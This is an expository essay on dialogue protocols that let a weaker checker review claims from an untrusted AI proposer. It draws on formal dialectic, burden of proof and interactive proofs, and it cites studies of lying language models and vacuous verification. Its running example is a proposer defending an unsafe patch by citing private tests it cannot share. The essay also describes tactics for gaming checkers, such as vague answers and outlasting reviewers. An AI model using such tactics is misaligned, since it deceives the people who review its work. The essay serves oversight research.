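# Structured dialogue protocols for honest and legible reasoning between an AI proposer and a checker

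## What a proposer-checker system is and what can go wrong in it

In a proposer-checker system, the proposer makes claims and answers questions about them, and the checker asks the questions and decides whether to accept the claims. For example, the proposer may be a language model that writes software, and the checker a programmer who decides whether to use it. The system is useful when the proposer can produce work that the checker could not have produced, or not in the time available, but may still be able to judge. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues (2021) describe a game between a powerful but untrusted proposer and a limited but trusted checker. They observe that the proposer's messages help the checker only as far as the checker can verify them. Other writers call the proposer a prover, proponent or consultant, and the checker a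 verifier, opponent or judge.

The claim is the statement under review, and the verdict is the decision that ends the review. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person questioning a language model. In its setup, the claim and any records it refers to stay fixed throughout, so that the proposer can't meet objections by quietly changing what it said. After every answer the checker accepts, rejects or asks again, and it rejects if it runs out of rounds. A protocol is a set of rules like these that defines which moves each side can make and how the exchange ends.

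### Human, model and program as checkers

Human checkers are now routine in software development. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, opens a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code), and a person approves it or sends it back. The person is limited mostly by time and attention. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For the AI-written ones, 61.1% wanted more evidence. About 55% would count their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with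 28.5% for a human-written one. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the extra care catches more errors.

A second language model, often a weaker one, can take the reviewer's place. It is cheap to run and does not get bored, but its knowledge is also limited. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs two models this way and warns that a checker near the limit of its ability may both reject true claims and miss flaws in bad arguments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the checker's verdicts fell to near chance, so the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

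A checker that is a program doesn't tire and can't be persuaded. Proof software accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The difficulty is then in the statement being checked, which may be narrower than a reader supposes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one processor type and operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors within that scope, but they don't show that a library computes the right answer.

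Sometimes the statement that gets checked contains hardly anything of what was intended. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for one set of coding tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no condition on their output, and only 1.9% had one that referred to anything defined in the separate specification. The verifier had correctly proved what there was to prove, such as that the program would terminate. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a condition can be meaningful without referring to the specification, since a programmer can write it directly into the program. But a condition that does refer to the specification can still be worthless. In their example, a program should return the largest number in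 a list, but the specification only requires a result that is not negative, so a program that returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7 passes.

Mathematics has the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof assistant Lean, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that, of 290 AI-generated results OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

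### The patch example

Suppose a language model proposes a patch, a small change to an existing program, and a reviewer has to decide whether to merge it. The proposer says the patch is safe (A). The checker objects that it removes a bounds check (B). The proposer replies that the caller does that check (C). The checker says the caller's check misses negative values (D). The proposer answers that private tests, which it cannot share, show otherwise (E).

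A bounds check makes sure that a position is inside a list before the program accesses the memory there. A list of ten items has positions 0 to 9. The deleted line rejected any position below 0 or above 9, but the caller, which is the code that calls the patched function, rejects only positions above 9. So −1 gets through, and the function reads whatever is in memory just before the list. The program may crash, or it may keep running and leak data.

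Up to D, each side could settle the other's point by reading the code. But the checker cannot run the tests mentioned in E, read them or find out whether they exist, so it cannot answer. If the protocol lets the last unanswered statement stand, the proposer wins with E, even if it made the tests up.

Even real tests might provide very little evidence. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied test files written by five coding agents and noted that a test without an explicit assertion runs the code without verifying what it does. Such a test could call the patched function with −1, read the stray memory, ignore the result and pass.

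The story resembles a dialogue in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006). Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag, and Olga answers with newspaper reports of airbags that expanded without cause. Paul accepts that the reports exist but disputes their reliability. He gives up the claim that his car is safe after Olga mentions its high top speed. Unlike Paul and Olga, who can both read the newspapers, the reviewer cannot read the tests.

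### False, unsupported, disputed, unverifiable

A careful reviewer would probably refuse the patch after E. The proposer learns very little from the refusal alone, because a reviewer would naturally answer "no" to a claim in any of four conditions.

A claim can be false, unsupported or disputed. A is false if a negative position can reach the function and do harm, which depends only on the program, not on what anyone has said about it. A claim is unsupported if the proposer has given no reason for it. A was unsupported when the exchange began, but it could have been true. A claim is disputed when an objection to it has no adequate answer, as with D's objection to C. C may still be true, because D might be mistaken, for example if an earlier function filters out negative numbers before the caller sees them.

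The remaining condition is that this checker has no means of testing the claim. The condition depends on both the claim and the checker's resources, so a change in either can remove it. In an example from the Xena post, Anthropic asked the blogger to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the blogger told Anthropic that no judgement was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the same proof compiled.

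A false claim needs a correction, an unsupported claim needs a reason, and a disputed claim needs an answer. More discussion usually doesn't help with an unverifiable claim; the checker needs either access to what would verify it or a different claim that it can test. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" doesn't show which of these is needed. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the checker returns "reject" both when a check fails and when time runs out, so the verdict means only that the review ended without acceptance. Human reviewers also block changes without finding that the code is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that 43.9% of respondents would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

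A checker can also give a finer verdict. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a message format for AI agents in which the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim fails if it is malformed or the evidence contradicts it. It counts as proven only if a party other than the sender recorded the event in a log that the sender cannot write to. "The tests passed" is therefore never proven on the sender's word alone, so E would not count as proven. In a benchmark with 712 false messages, the receiver rejected 626, let 76 through with the claim marked unproven, and wrongly accepted 10. All 10 cited a test run that had passed before later code changes made the tests fail.

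This result is strong, but it applies only to four types of claim about recorded events, such as approvals and test runs. The format doesn't handle "the patch is safe" because that is not an event. The term "unproven" also still doesn't distinguish a sender who offers no evidence from one whose evidence the receiver cannot match to the claim.

### Honesty in belief and honesty on the record

A rule that simply required the proposer to be honest would be ambiguous, because honesty can mean saying what one believes or standing by what one has publicly said.

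Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants the hearer to accept as true. They measure accuracy separately, by whether the belief fits the facts. A proposer that sincerely says the caller's check is complete is therefore honest even if the check is incomplete. To detect lies, they first asked a model about a fact in a situation that gave it a motive to answer falsely, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and compared the answers. They tested 30 models of the time, and none of those they report on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

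That method depends on a second conversation in which the model has no motive to lie, and the reviewer of the patch has only the first. Even the second conversation provides only more statements. Ren and colleagues count an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This seems a reasonable working definition for a benchmark, but it would be a weak one against a proposer that expected the second round of questions and prepared the same false answer for both.

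Standing by one's word is easier to enforce than sincerity because everything relevant is on the record. Prakken defines commitments as publicly declared points of view and assumes no connection between them and beliefs; an accused person may defend his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. A protocol can keep a list of each side's commitments (called a commitment store in formal dialectic) and apply rules to it, but those rules can't cover beliefs that are never stated. If the proposer says at C that the caller does the check, and later says that it never relied on the caller, a rule can require it to withdraw one of these statements.

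The second sort of honesty is weaker but still useful, because every statement the proposer has to stand by gives the checker one more thing to test. C, for example, led the checker to the flaw in D. But a proposer that knows about −1 can avoid mentioning it without breaking any rule of consistency, as long as it never contradicts itself.

### Legibility, soundness and completeness

Reasoning is legible if a weaker checker can follow it and judge it correctly. Bad reasoning can be legible, as it was in C, which pointed to code that the checker could open, so the checker found the gap in one move. E is a simple sentence, but it isn't legible because the checker can't see the reasoning behind it. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use a narrower notion called checkability, which they can train for. It requires that the proposer always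 give correct and convincing solutions, and that no "sneaky" proposer from the same family of models can get a wrong solution past the checker. They acknowledge that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) argues that including correctness in the definition is unnatural, because a model may get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable proofs for others.

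Soundness and completeness are properties of the whole protocol. *iSMC* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to the automatic checking of system designs, defines them with no allowance for error. Completeness means that an honest proposer can get every true claim accepted. Soundness means that no proposer, honest or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted, and this includes proposers that nobody has thought of yet. Some error is unavoidable with a human checker, so Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on the probability of accepting a false claim and the probability of failing to accept a true claim from an honest proposer.

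Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Between these extremes, each added check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true one another chance to fail, because the proposer may answer badly or the person may misread a record. The same problem arises with private tests. A rule that gives E no weight keeps out invented tests, but it also turns away an honest proposer whose tests are thorough and confidential. This drawback looks small for the patch, since an honest proposer could write a public test for −1 in a few minutes. It would be larger where the evidence is confidential by nature, as with medical records.

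### Where the rules come from

Formal dialectic, whose modern study Prakken traces to Charles Hamblin's work in 1970 and 1971, sets rules for which moves each side may make, what those moves commit it to, and when the dialogue ends. Such rules would settle whether "I have tests that I cannot share" is a permissible answer to D. Argumentation theory works out which arguments in a set survive the attacks between them. Even under its most sceptical standard, the grounded semantics, A would survive if E defeated D and nothing attacked E, whether or not anyone had verified E. Interactive proofs, which Zhang and colleagues take from the 1989 work of Goldwasser and others, fill this gap by counting a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it. For example, an organiser can pick one requirement of a conference schedule at random and compare it with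 the original records. A schedule with a clash might fail this check whatever the proposer said. Move E could not have exposed an unsafe patch, because it gave the checker nothing to run.

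## Dialogue games: moves, replies and public commitments

Formal dialectic treats an argument between two parties as a game with fixed moves. Citing Carlson (1983), Prakken explains that logic defines when a statement is true, whereas a dialogue system defines when making that statement is appropriate.

Hamblin, a logician, set out the approach in his book *Fallacies* (1970) and in a paper a year later. Jim Mackenzie, who attended Hamblin's seminar, describes the project in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011). The task was to pick out the legal dialogues from among all possible ones. You assume that the dialogue has been legal so far and ask what the next utterance must be for it to stay legal. For example, if one person asks "Is it the case that p?", the other must speak next and must say "p", "not p" or "I'm not sure". The rules never mention beliefs or other inner states.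 (A separate tradition, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz founded, uses similar games to explain the meaning of words like "and" and "if", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022).)

In Hamblin's illustrative system, two players take turns and each has a commitment store. As Walton explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (2011), a player is committed to what he states, to what he agrees to when someone else states it, and to what clearly follows from either. Later systems are less demanding. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes one in which a store may contain contradictions and need not contain everything that follows from its contents. A contradiction matters only when the other player notices it and demands a resolution.

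The rules also depend on what the dialogue is for. Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguished six types of dialogue by their goals. The goal is to resolve a difference of opinion in persuasion, to reach a deal in negotiation, to pass on information in information seeking, to choose a course of action in deliberation, and to prove or disprove something in inquiry. The sixth type, the quarrel, is a substitute for a fight. Walton's later list adds discovery, the search for the best hypothesis.

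Most formal dialogue systems are for persuasion, and two-person persuasion is zero-sum, so one side can win only if the other loses. Walton points out that each side then does best by making as few commitments as possible and drawing as many as possible out of the opponent. This gives a proposer a reason to answer vaguely, which leaves the checker little to test. A code review should perhaps be more like an inquiry, in which the parties cooperate and aim for a proof strong enough that nobody needs to reopen the question. But a checker that doesn't trust the proposer can't rely on its cooperation, so the persuasion rules are safer to study.

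### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken's 2006 survey describes what these systems have in common. The topic language contains the statements under discussion, such as "the patch is safe". The communication language contains the moves a speaker can make with a statement, such as claiming, questioning or withdrawing it. A system may also have a context, K, a fixed and consistent body of knowledge that nobody may dispute during the dialogue, such as the relevant laws in a court case. A logic determines which statements follow from others.

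Three sets of rules then govern the play:

- The protocol is a function P that takes the context and the dialogue so far, d, and returns the set of moves allowed next. Adding a move m to d gives a legal dialogue exactly when d is legal and m is in P(K, d). The dialogue terminates when this set is empty.
- The effect rules determine each party's commitment store after each move. The new store depends only on the move and on the stores just before it.
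- The outcome rules determine who has won and who has lost.

Outcome rules come in two kinds. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the parties' commitment stores. The proposer wins if its claim ends up in every store, and the opponent wins if the claim ends up in none. In conflict resolution, the outcome can go against what a party still maintains, as when a court convicts a suspect who still pleads innocence. Under pure persuasion, a checker accepts a claim by conceding it, so the protocol is only as sound as the checker's judgement about when to concede.

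### Six moves and their effects

The following table combines the usual replies and effects. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a revised version of the survey, adds counterarguments to the permitted replies.

| Move | What the speaker does | Permitted replies | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | why p; claim not-p; concede p | adds p |
| why p | asks for reasons for p | p since S; retract p | none |
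| p since S | gives the statements in S as reasons for p | why or concede, for any statement in S; a counterargument | adds the statements in S; in some systems also p, or "if S then p" |
| concede p | accepts p | none | adds p |
| retract p | declares no commitment to p | none | removes p if it was there |
| question p | asks whether the hearer holds p | claim p; claim not-p; retract p | none |

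"Why p" and "question p" are easy to confuse. "Why p" challenges the hearer to defend p, while "question p" only asks for the hearer's position on p. Answering "question p" with "retract p" means something like "I don't know".

Players are obliged to reply only in a loose sense. Prakken notes that some protocols let a player postpone an answer or ignore a challenge that has become irrelevant. Strictly, a player whose turn it is only has to make some allowed move. Hamblin's rule for answering "why" was looser still, since it let the speaker repeat the assertion.

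### The patch as a formal dialogue

The five remarks about the patch become eight moves. In the table, "safe" stands for "the patch is safe", "removed" for "the patch removes a bounds check", "caller" for "the caller does the same check", "negatives" for "the caller's check lets negative positions through", and "tests" for "private tests show that it does not let them through".

| | Speaker | Move | Added to the speaker's store | Remark |
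|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | claim safe | safe | A |
| 2 | Checker | claim not-safe | not-safe | B |
| 3 | Proposer | why not-safe | | |
| 4 | Checker | not-safe since removed | removed | B |
| 5 | Proposer | concede removed | removed | C |
| 6 | Proposer | so what, since caller | caller | C |
| 7 | Checker | not-caller since negatives | negatives | D |
| 8 | Proposer | not-negatives since tests | tests | E |

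Nobody made move 3 in the original exchange. The reply table requires it, because a player can answer a bare claim with a counterclaim but not directly with an argument. Move 5 makes explicit something that remark C took for granted. Move 6 is an undercutting argument, which accepts the checker's reason but denies that it supports the conclusion. (Whoever translates the prose makes several such choices, and they can change what the parties have committed themselves to.)

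At the end the stores contain at least the following:

- Proposer: safe, removed, caller, tests.
- Checker: not-safe, removed, negatives.

In systems where an argument also commits its speaker to the conclusion, the proposer's store gains "not-negatives" and the checker's gains "not-caller".

The encoding makes it easy to see that the proposer never gave a reason for "safe". The checker could have asked for one at move 2 with "why safe", which would have added nothing to its own store. Instead, it claimed "not-safe", which it then had to defend.

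The stores also treat "removed" and "tests" alike, although both parties can see the removal in the code and only the proposer can see the tests. A commitment store records who has committed to a statement, not whether anyone has verified it. Whether move 8 succeeds therefore depends on the outcome rule. Under pure persuasion, nobody has won yet because "safe" is in only one store. The proposer is ahead only under a rule that lets unanswered moves stand.

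The checker can still play "why tests", which requires the proposer to give a reason or retract, but "question" may work better. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says that a suspect was at home with him one day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away during the summer holiday. Similarly, the checker could ask whether the private tests call the function with −1, and then what the function does in that case. If the proposer answers that it reports an error, the checker can test that answer by running the function with −1, because the code is public even though the tests are private.

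Such questions don't reveal their purpose at first, so a protocol that requires every move to attack or accept an earlier one would forbid them. Prakken counts this as a drawback of his own framework. Walton and Krabbe's system has a "question" move, but players can also use it to wander off the subject.

### Claims that bind the listener

In the table above, a move changes only the speaker's store. In the system DC, which Mackenzie published in 1979 to study circular arguments, a move can change both players' stores. *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games* (Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng, 2000) restates DC's rules move by move. When one player asserts a statement, it enters both stores and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges or withdraws it, so silence counts as consent. *Dialethic Dialogue* defends a similar rule on the ground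 that we mostly believe what people say.

That is a poor rule for a checker that faces an untrusted proposer, though it may be reasonable between colleagues. After move 8 the checker would hold "tests" by default. If it ran out of time then, the record would show it committed to a statement it had no means of testing. The checker also falls behind, because in DC an answer to "why q" adds two statements to both stores, the reason p and the conditional "if p then q", and the checker can challenge only one of them in its next turn.

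Disagreeing with a claim doesn't keep it out of the checker's commitment store either. *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003) describes two programs, Simon and Chris, that debated capital punishment under a slightly amended DC, choosing at random among the moves their strategies generated. In one dialogue, Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable and Chris said that it was not. Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in its store, although Chris had stated only one of the two views and Simon's claim had put the other there. A reviewer who answered "the patch is safe" with "the patch is not safe" would be open to the same demand.

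Yuan and colleagues judged 19 of the 258 legal moves in their transcripts to be fallacious. They also judged that the referee program was wrong in 24 of its 35 interventions. The figures show that the rules permit these problems, but they don't predict how often people would run into them, because the programs chose at random and the researchers relied on their own intuitions about what was fallacious.

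The researchers then designed a replacement, DE, which keeps a player's assertions apart from statements the player has merely let pass. A player may challenge only what the other has asserted, and denying a statement removes it from the list of those let pass. This mostly solves Chris's problem, but three times in 146 legal moves under DE, one player demanded that the other resolve a contradiction with something it had accepted only by silence. Yuan and colleagues suggest allowing such demands only about assertions.

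Walton and Krabbe's system for "permissive persuasion dialogues" (PPD) avoids the problem by ruling out silence. A player must reply to everything in the other's last turn except concessions and retractions, and must concede or challenge every premise of every argument. The system also separates assertions, which a player must defend on request, from concessions, which a player need not defend. No statement can then enter the checker's store just because the checker overlooked it. However, these rules require many replies, which would be a heavy burden for a reviewer who already can't keep up with the code. A proposer-checker system could require fewer replies by adding statements to the checker's store only through the checker's own explicit moves, and treating everything the checker hasn't reached as undecided.

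DC's consistency rules are also lenient. A player can demand a resolution only for what Mackenzie called immediate consequences and immediate inconsistencies, which are those that a single familiar step of reasoning reveals. In Prakken's example, someone who holds p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" is immediately committed to q but not to r. A proposer could therefore refuse to accept r without breaking a rule. The checker would first have to get the proposer to state q, which would put r one step away. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, report that Mackenzie wanted to find out which steps count as familiar by observing which ones people think it bizarre to deny.

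### Arguments with a missing step

People rarely state every step of an argument. "The tests pass, so negative positions don't get through" assumes, without saying so, that the tests would fail if negative positions did get through. Some protocols ban such arguments, but this makes the dialogue very laborious. DC and PPD allow them but commit the speaker to the missing conditional, "if these premises, then this conclusion".

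This condition is useful to a checker that can't examine the premises. At move 8 the proposer becomes committed to "if tests, then not-negatives". The checker can't see the tests, but it can challenge the conditional by asking whether the tests use negative positions and whether they fail when the function reads stray memory. An honest proposer should be able to answer without sharing confidential data. A dishonest one can invent answers, but it then has to keep more statements consistent with each other and with the code.

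The rule protects a checker only if the checker uses it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' dialogues, Chris asked why scientific techniques would guarantee the success of justice, and Simon answered that murderers should receive capital punishment. The game allowed this answer, and both players became committed to the absurd conditional that if murderers should receive capital punishment, then scientific techniques would guarantee the success of justice. They remained committed to it until Chris chose to object.

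PPD requires the checker to respond to the conditional, which can also cause problems because PPD's logic does not allow exceptions. If Olga concedes that Paul's car has an airbag and that cars with airbags are safe, she must concede that the car is safe or withdraw one of her earlier concessions. She can't hold that airbags usually make cars safe but that this car is an exception. Prakken notes that PPD also bans explicit counterarguments, so Paul can't reply that newspapers are unreliable. He can only challenge the step from the newspaper reports to Olga's conclusion.

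### Endless questions and circular answers

A checker that can always ask "why" never has to accept an unsupported premise, but the dialogue may never end. The proposer claims p, the checker asks why, the proposer gives q, the checker asks why q, and so on. Whenever the questioning stops, the last reason given has no support. An obstructive checker can block a true claim by continuing to ask, and Prakken admits that players in his framework can avoid losing by continuing to attack. A dishonest proposer can also benefit if it can invent reasons indefinitely and the protocol accepts the claim when the checker gives up.

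DC has no final state. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that players can always introduce new statements, so the argument can continue forever. PPD ends after a fixed number of turns, with no winner unless one side has given in. PPD's rule is the safer default because a proposer gains nothing by outlasting the checker.

A better solution is to give the questions a stopping point. Prakken observes that termination can generally be proved only if premises must come from the context or from the players' stored beliefs. For the patch, the context could contain the code, the language manual and the results of tests that both sides can run. "Why removed" would end with the deleted line. "Tests" is not in that context, so the proposer would have to connect it to something that is, or the checker would have to knowingly concede it.

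Walton proposes that the parties agree at the start on a set of common knowledge, such as that Los Angeles is in California. Neither party has to prove these statements, and neither can later retract them. The choice of what to include matters, because if a proposer could add "our private test suite is reliable", the checker would have conceded the main point before the review began.

Mackenzie's rule against circular support prevents one kind of endless dialogue. In DC, when a player asks "why p", the challenge goes into that player's store, and while it remains there the other player may not answer any later challenge with p. Suppose the proposer says that the patch is safe because the tests pass, and the checker challenges both statements. The proposer then can't defend the claim that the tests pass by saying that the patch is safe.

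Yuan and colleagues found that the rule blocks some reasonable arguments and allows some circular ones. In one dialogue, Simon asked why innocent people get killed, and Chris gave a reason that Simon didn't object to. Chris later tried to answer another question by saying that innocent people get killed, but the referee refused this because Simon's earlier challenge was still on record. In another dialogue, Chris supported a statement with his own main thesis, which was the point in dispute. The rule allowed this because Simon had contradicted the thesis but never asked "why" about it.

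DE fixes this by allowing a reason if the challenger holds it, if it follows in one step from what the challenger holds, or if it has never been in the challenger's store. The researchers found no circular arguments among the 11 legal answers to challenges under DE, but 7 of the 11 were legal because the statement was new. Without a provision for new statements, nobody could introduce a new reason. But the provision also means that a rule against circular arguments doesn't stop move 8, because "I have private tests" is a new statement.

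### Rules about what a speaker believes

None of these rules forbids the proposer to invent the tests. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) designed a system that would, by making the legal moves depend on what the players believe. Each player has a stored set of beliefs and an attitude to assertion:

- A confident player may assert anything for which it can construct an argument.
- A careful player may do so only if it also can't construct a stronger counterargument.
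- A thoughtful player may assert only what it can support with an acceptable argument, meaning one that holds up under grounded semantics against the counterarguments available to it.

Listeners have corresponding attitudes to acceptance, called credulous, cautious and skeptical. A player reasons from its own beliefs and both sides' commitments.

The last provision can, surprisingly, reward a player for withholding its reasons. In an example from Prakken, White believes q and "if q then p", Black believes that q is false, and White claims p. Black must now reason with White's commitments, which include p, so p itself gives Black a trivial argument for p. Black has no argument against p and therefore has to concede, even if its attitude is skeptical. If White had given its reason, Black could have attacked q. A proposer would thus do better to say only that the patch is safe than to explain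 why. Prakken suggests letting players reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or letting them take the reliability of the source into account.

There is still a good case for rules of this sort, because they exclude lies by definition and make it possible to prove things about the outcome. Parsons and McBurney proved for one protocol that if both players end up committed to a claim, their combined beliefs support it, although the result doesn't hold for another protocol in the same family. The dialogues are also short and certain to end. By contrast, Prakken acknowledges that players can lie in his framework, where the rules allow a proponent to cite a premise it doesn't believe.

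The objection to such a rule is that outsiders can't tell whether a player is following it. Prakken says that a protocol has a public semantics if the legal moves never depend on the players' beliefs, so anyone with the transcript can check every move. A protocol that requires careful assertion lacks this property, because the checker would need a list of the proposer's beliefs to enforce the rule. The formal papers include such a list by stipulation, but a language model doesn't come with one.

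Public commitments avoid the problem. Moore and Hobbes compare the commitment store to a slate that anyone can inspect, and add that a machine can then take part in an argument without anyone having to grant that it has beliefs. Commitments also fit adversarial dialogue better. Venant, Asher and Dégremont observe in *Credibility and its Attacks* that a debater may ask a question she already knows the answer to, in order to get her opponent on record.

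For an untrusted proposer the objection seems decisive, since a rule doesn't protect the checker if only the proposer can tell when it is broken. The attitudes can still be a goal in designing the proposer, and those who favour public rules would treat them that way. Part of their content can also become a public rule. The protocol can require the proposer to state an argument along with each claim, rather than just be able to construct one, and can refuse arguments that merely repeat their conclusion. The checker can see whether the proposer has complied, but must still find out whether the premises are true.

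## Burden of proof: who must support a claim and what happens by default

A rule that requires an argument for every claim needs a second rule for when none is given. In Hamblin's system, a player who is asked "Why A?" can assert A again, say he isn't committed to A, or give a reason B and the conditional "if B then A". Walton notes that this differs from the usual rule on burden of proof, which requires anyone who makes a claim to support it if challenged.

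Letting a player answer "Why A?" by repeating A allows an unsupported claim to stand. The proposer can answer "Why is the patch safe?" with "The patch is safe" as often as the checker asks, and the claim stays in its commitment store. Hamblin probably allowed repetition because a player may be asked to defend something he never said and needs some way of stating his position. Hamblin considered preventing such questions with a rule that players may ask "Why A?" only if the hearer is committed to A, but he didn't insist on it.

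Under rule 8a of Walton and Krabbe's system PPD, when one party challenges an assertion, the other must give at least one argument for it in the next move. The argument need not be a good one, so a proposer challenged on a claim that something is safe could comply by answering "private tests show that it is safe". Hamblin discussed a much stricter rule, under which reasons must be statements that both players already accept. That rule would exclude the appeal to private tests, but also any new evidence that the checker hadn't yet examined, and Hamblin thought it unnecessarily strong. A checker therefore needs to settle how strong an argument must be and who loses if it falls short.

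### Burdens on a move and burdens on the whole dialogue

Walton separates global from local burdens of proof. The parties fix the global burden at the start, and it determines who has won at the end. A local burden arises when one party challenges a particular assertion during the dialogue. If the reviewer will refuse the patch unless the proposer shows that it is safe, the global burden is on the proposer. The checker can still acquire local burdens. For example, it asserted that the caller's check misses negative values, so the proposer may ask it for a reason.

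Walton reports that Hahn and Oaksford (2007) doubt whether persuasion dialogues need local burdens. They argue that leaving one questioned claim unsupported has only a small effect on whether a party eventually persuades the other. Walton accepts the doubt as legitimate, since both sides already want to support the claims they rely on. However, this incentive works only if the listener notices a missing answer. A reviewer with forty comments may forget one, and then the proposer loses nothing by ignoring it. A local burden helps because even a simple program can list the challenges that have no reply.

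In law, *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) distinguishes the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the tactical burden. *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (Prakken and Sartor, 2018) expresses each as a question about who loses.

| Burden | Who loses on a point if… | Where it comes from | Can it shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | nobody offers evidence on it? | the law, or the protocol | No. It lapses once the party has met it |
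| Persuasion | the evidence is balanced at the end? | the law, or the protocol | No |
| Tactical | the dialogue stops now? | the state of the argument | Yes, any number of times |

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a contract exists because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. He has the burdens of production and persuasion for both facts. If two witnesses say that she accepted, she will probably lose unless she responds, so she has a tactical burden. She only has to raise enough doubt about the witnesses, because the plaintiff must still persuade the court that she accepted. If she instead claims that she was insane when she accepted, she has the burdens of production and persuasion, because insanity is a legal exception. If the evidence about her insanity is balanced, the plaintiff wins.

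People often say that "the burden of proof has shifted" when only the tactical burden has. After the checker pointed out the gap for negative values, the proposer had the tactical burden because it was likely to lose unless it responded. If the private tests count as evidence, that burden passes to the checker. But whatever is said during the review, the proposer still has to persuade the checker that the patch is safe.

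Somebody has to assign the burdens of production and persuasion. In Prakken (2008), *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, a neutral judge decides who must produce evidence. In its example, the plaintiff relies on a signed contract and the defendant denies the signature, so the judge tells the plaintiff to prove it genuine. The defendant later produces what looks like a court document declaring him insane. When the plaintiff disputes it, the judge tells the plaintiff to prove it a forgery, because the document looks official. Ghosh's message format similarly distinguishes a sender's own word from a log that the sender can't write to. Most proposer-checker systems have no separate judge, so the protocol would have to assign these burdens in advance. Otherwise the proposer could wear the checker down by disputing the burden at every step.

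### The stolen rake

Walton illustrates an attempt to shift the burden of proof with a short dispute. Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and Dana denies it. When Dana asks for reasons, Alfred says that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard, and then that Mary saw him do it. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred could have answered that this is no reason to think Mary is lying now, or asked Dana to prove that Mary had lied. Instead, he asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought it.

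Some people would call Alfred's question a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, because he avoids the point about Mary and treats a lack of proof of innocence as support for guilt. The question backfires here because nobody can steal his own property, so the bill of sale damages Alfred's case far more than the doubt about Mary did. The bill isn't quite conclusive, since Bob could have sold the rake to Kathy afterwards. Walton adds that it may be fair to demand stronger proof from Alfred because an accusation of theft is serious, but that Dana would win even if both sides faced the same standard.

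Without the bill of sale, Dana would have had more difficulty. Dana had asserted that Bob didn't steal the rake, so Alfred was entitled to ask for support. Dana could then have withdrawn the assertion and kept only the doubt about Mary. Alfred would still have had to prove the theft, using a witness whose honesty was in question.

In the patch example, the proposer could make Alfred's move by saying "show me an input that breaks it". This would backfire too, because the checker can run the function with −1. The request would be more effective against a checker that had only a suspicion. If that checker found no such input, the proposer might say that the patch had survived scrutiny, but the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the patch fails for exactly one 32-bit number. A thousand random tests would have about one chance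 in 4.3 million of finding it. A checker weaker than the proposer will often miss real flaws.

The proposer can fairly ask the checker for an input that breaks the patch if the checker has said that one exists. If the checker has only asked why the patch is safe, it has asserted nothing and has nothing to prove. A protocol can therefore allow the request in both cases, as long as failure to answer defeats only the checker's own assertion and never counts as support for the patch.

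### Proof standards in Carneades

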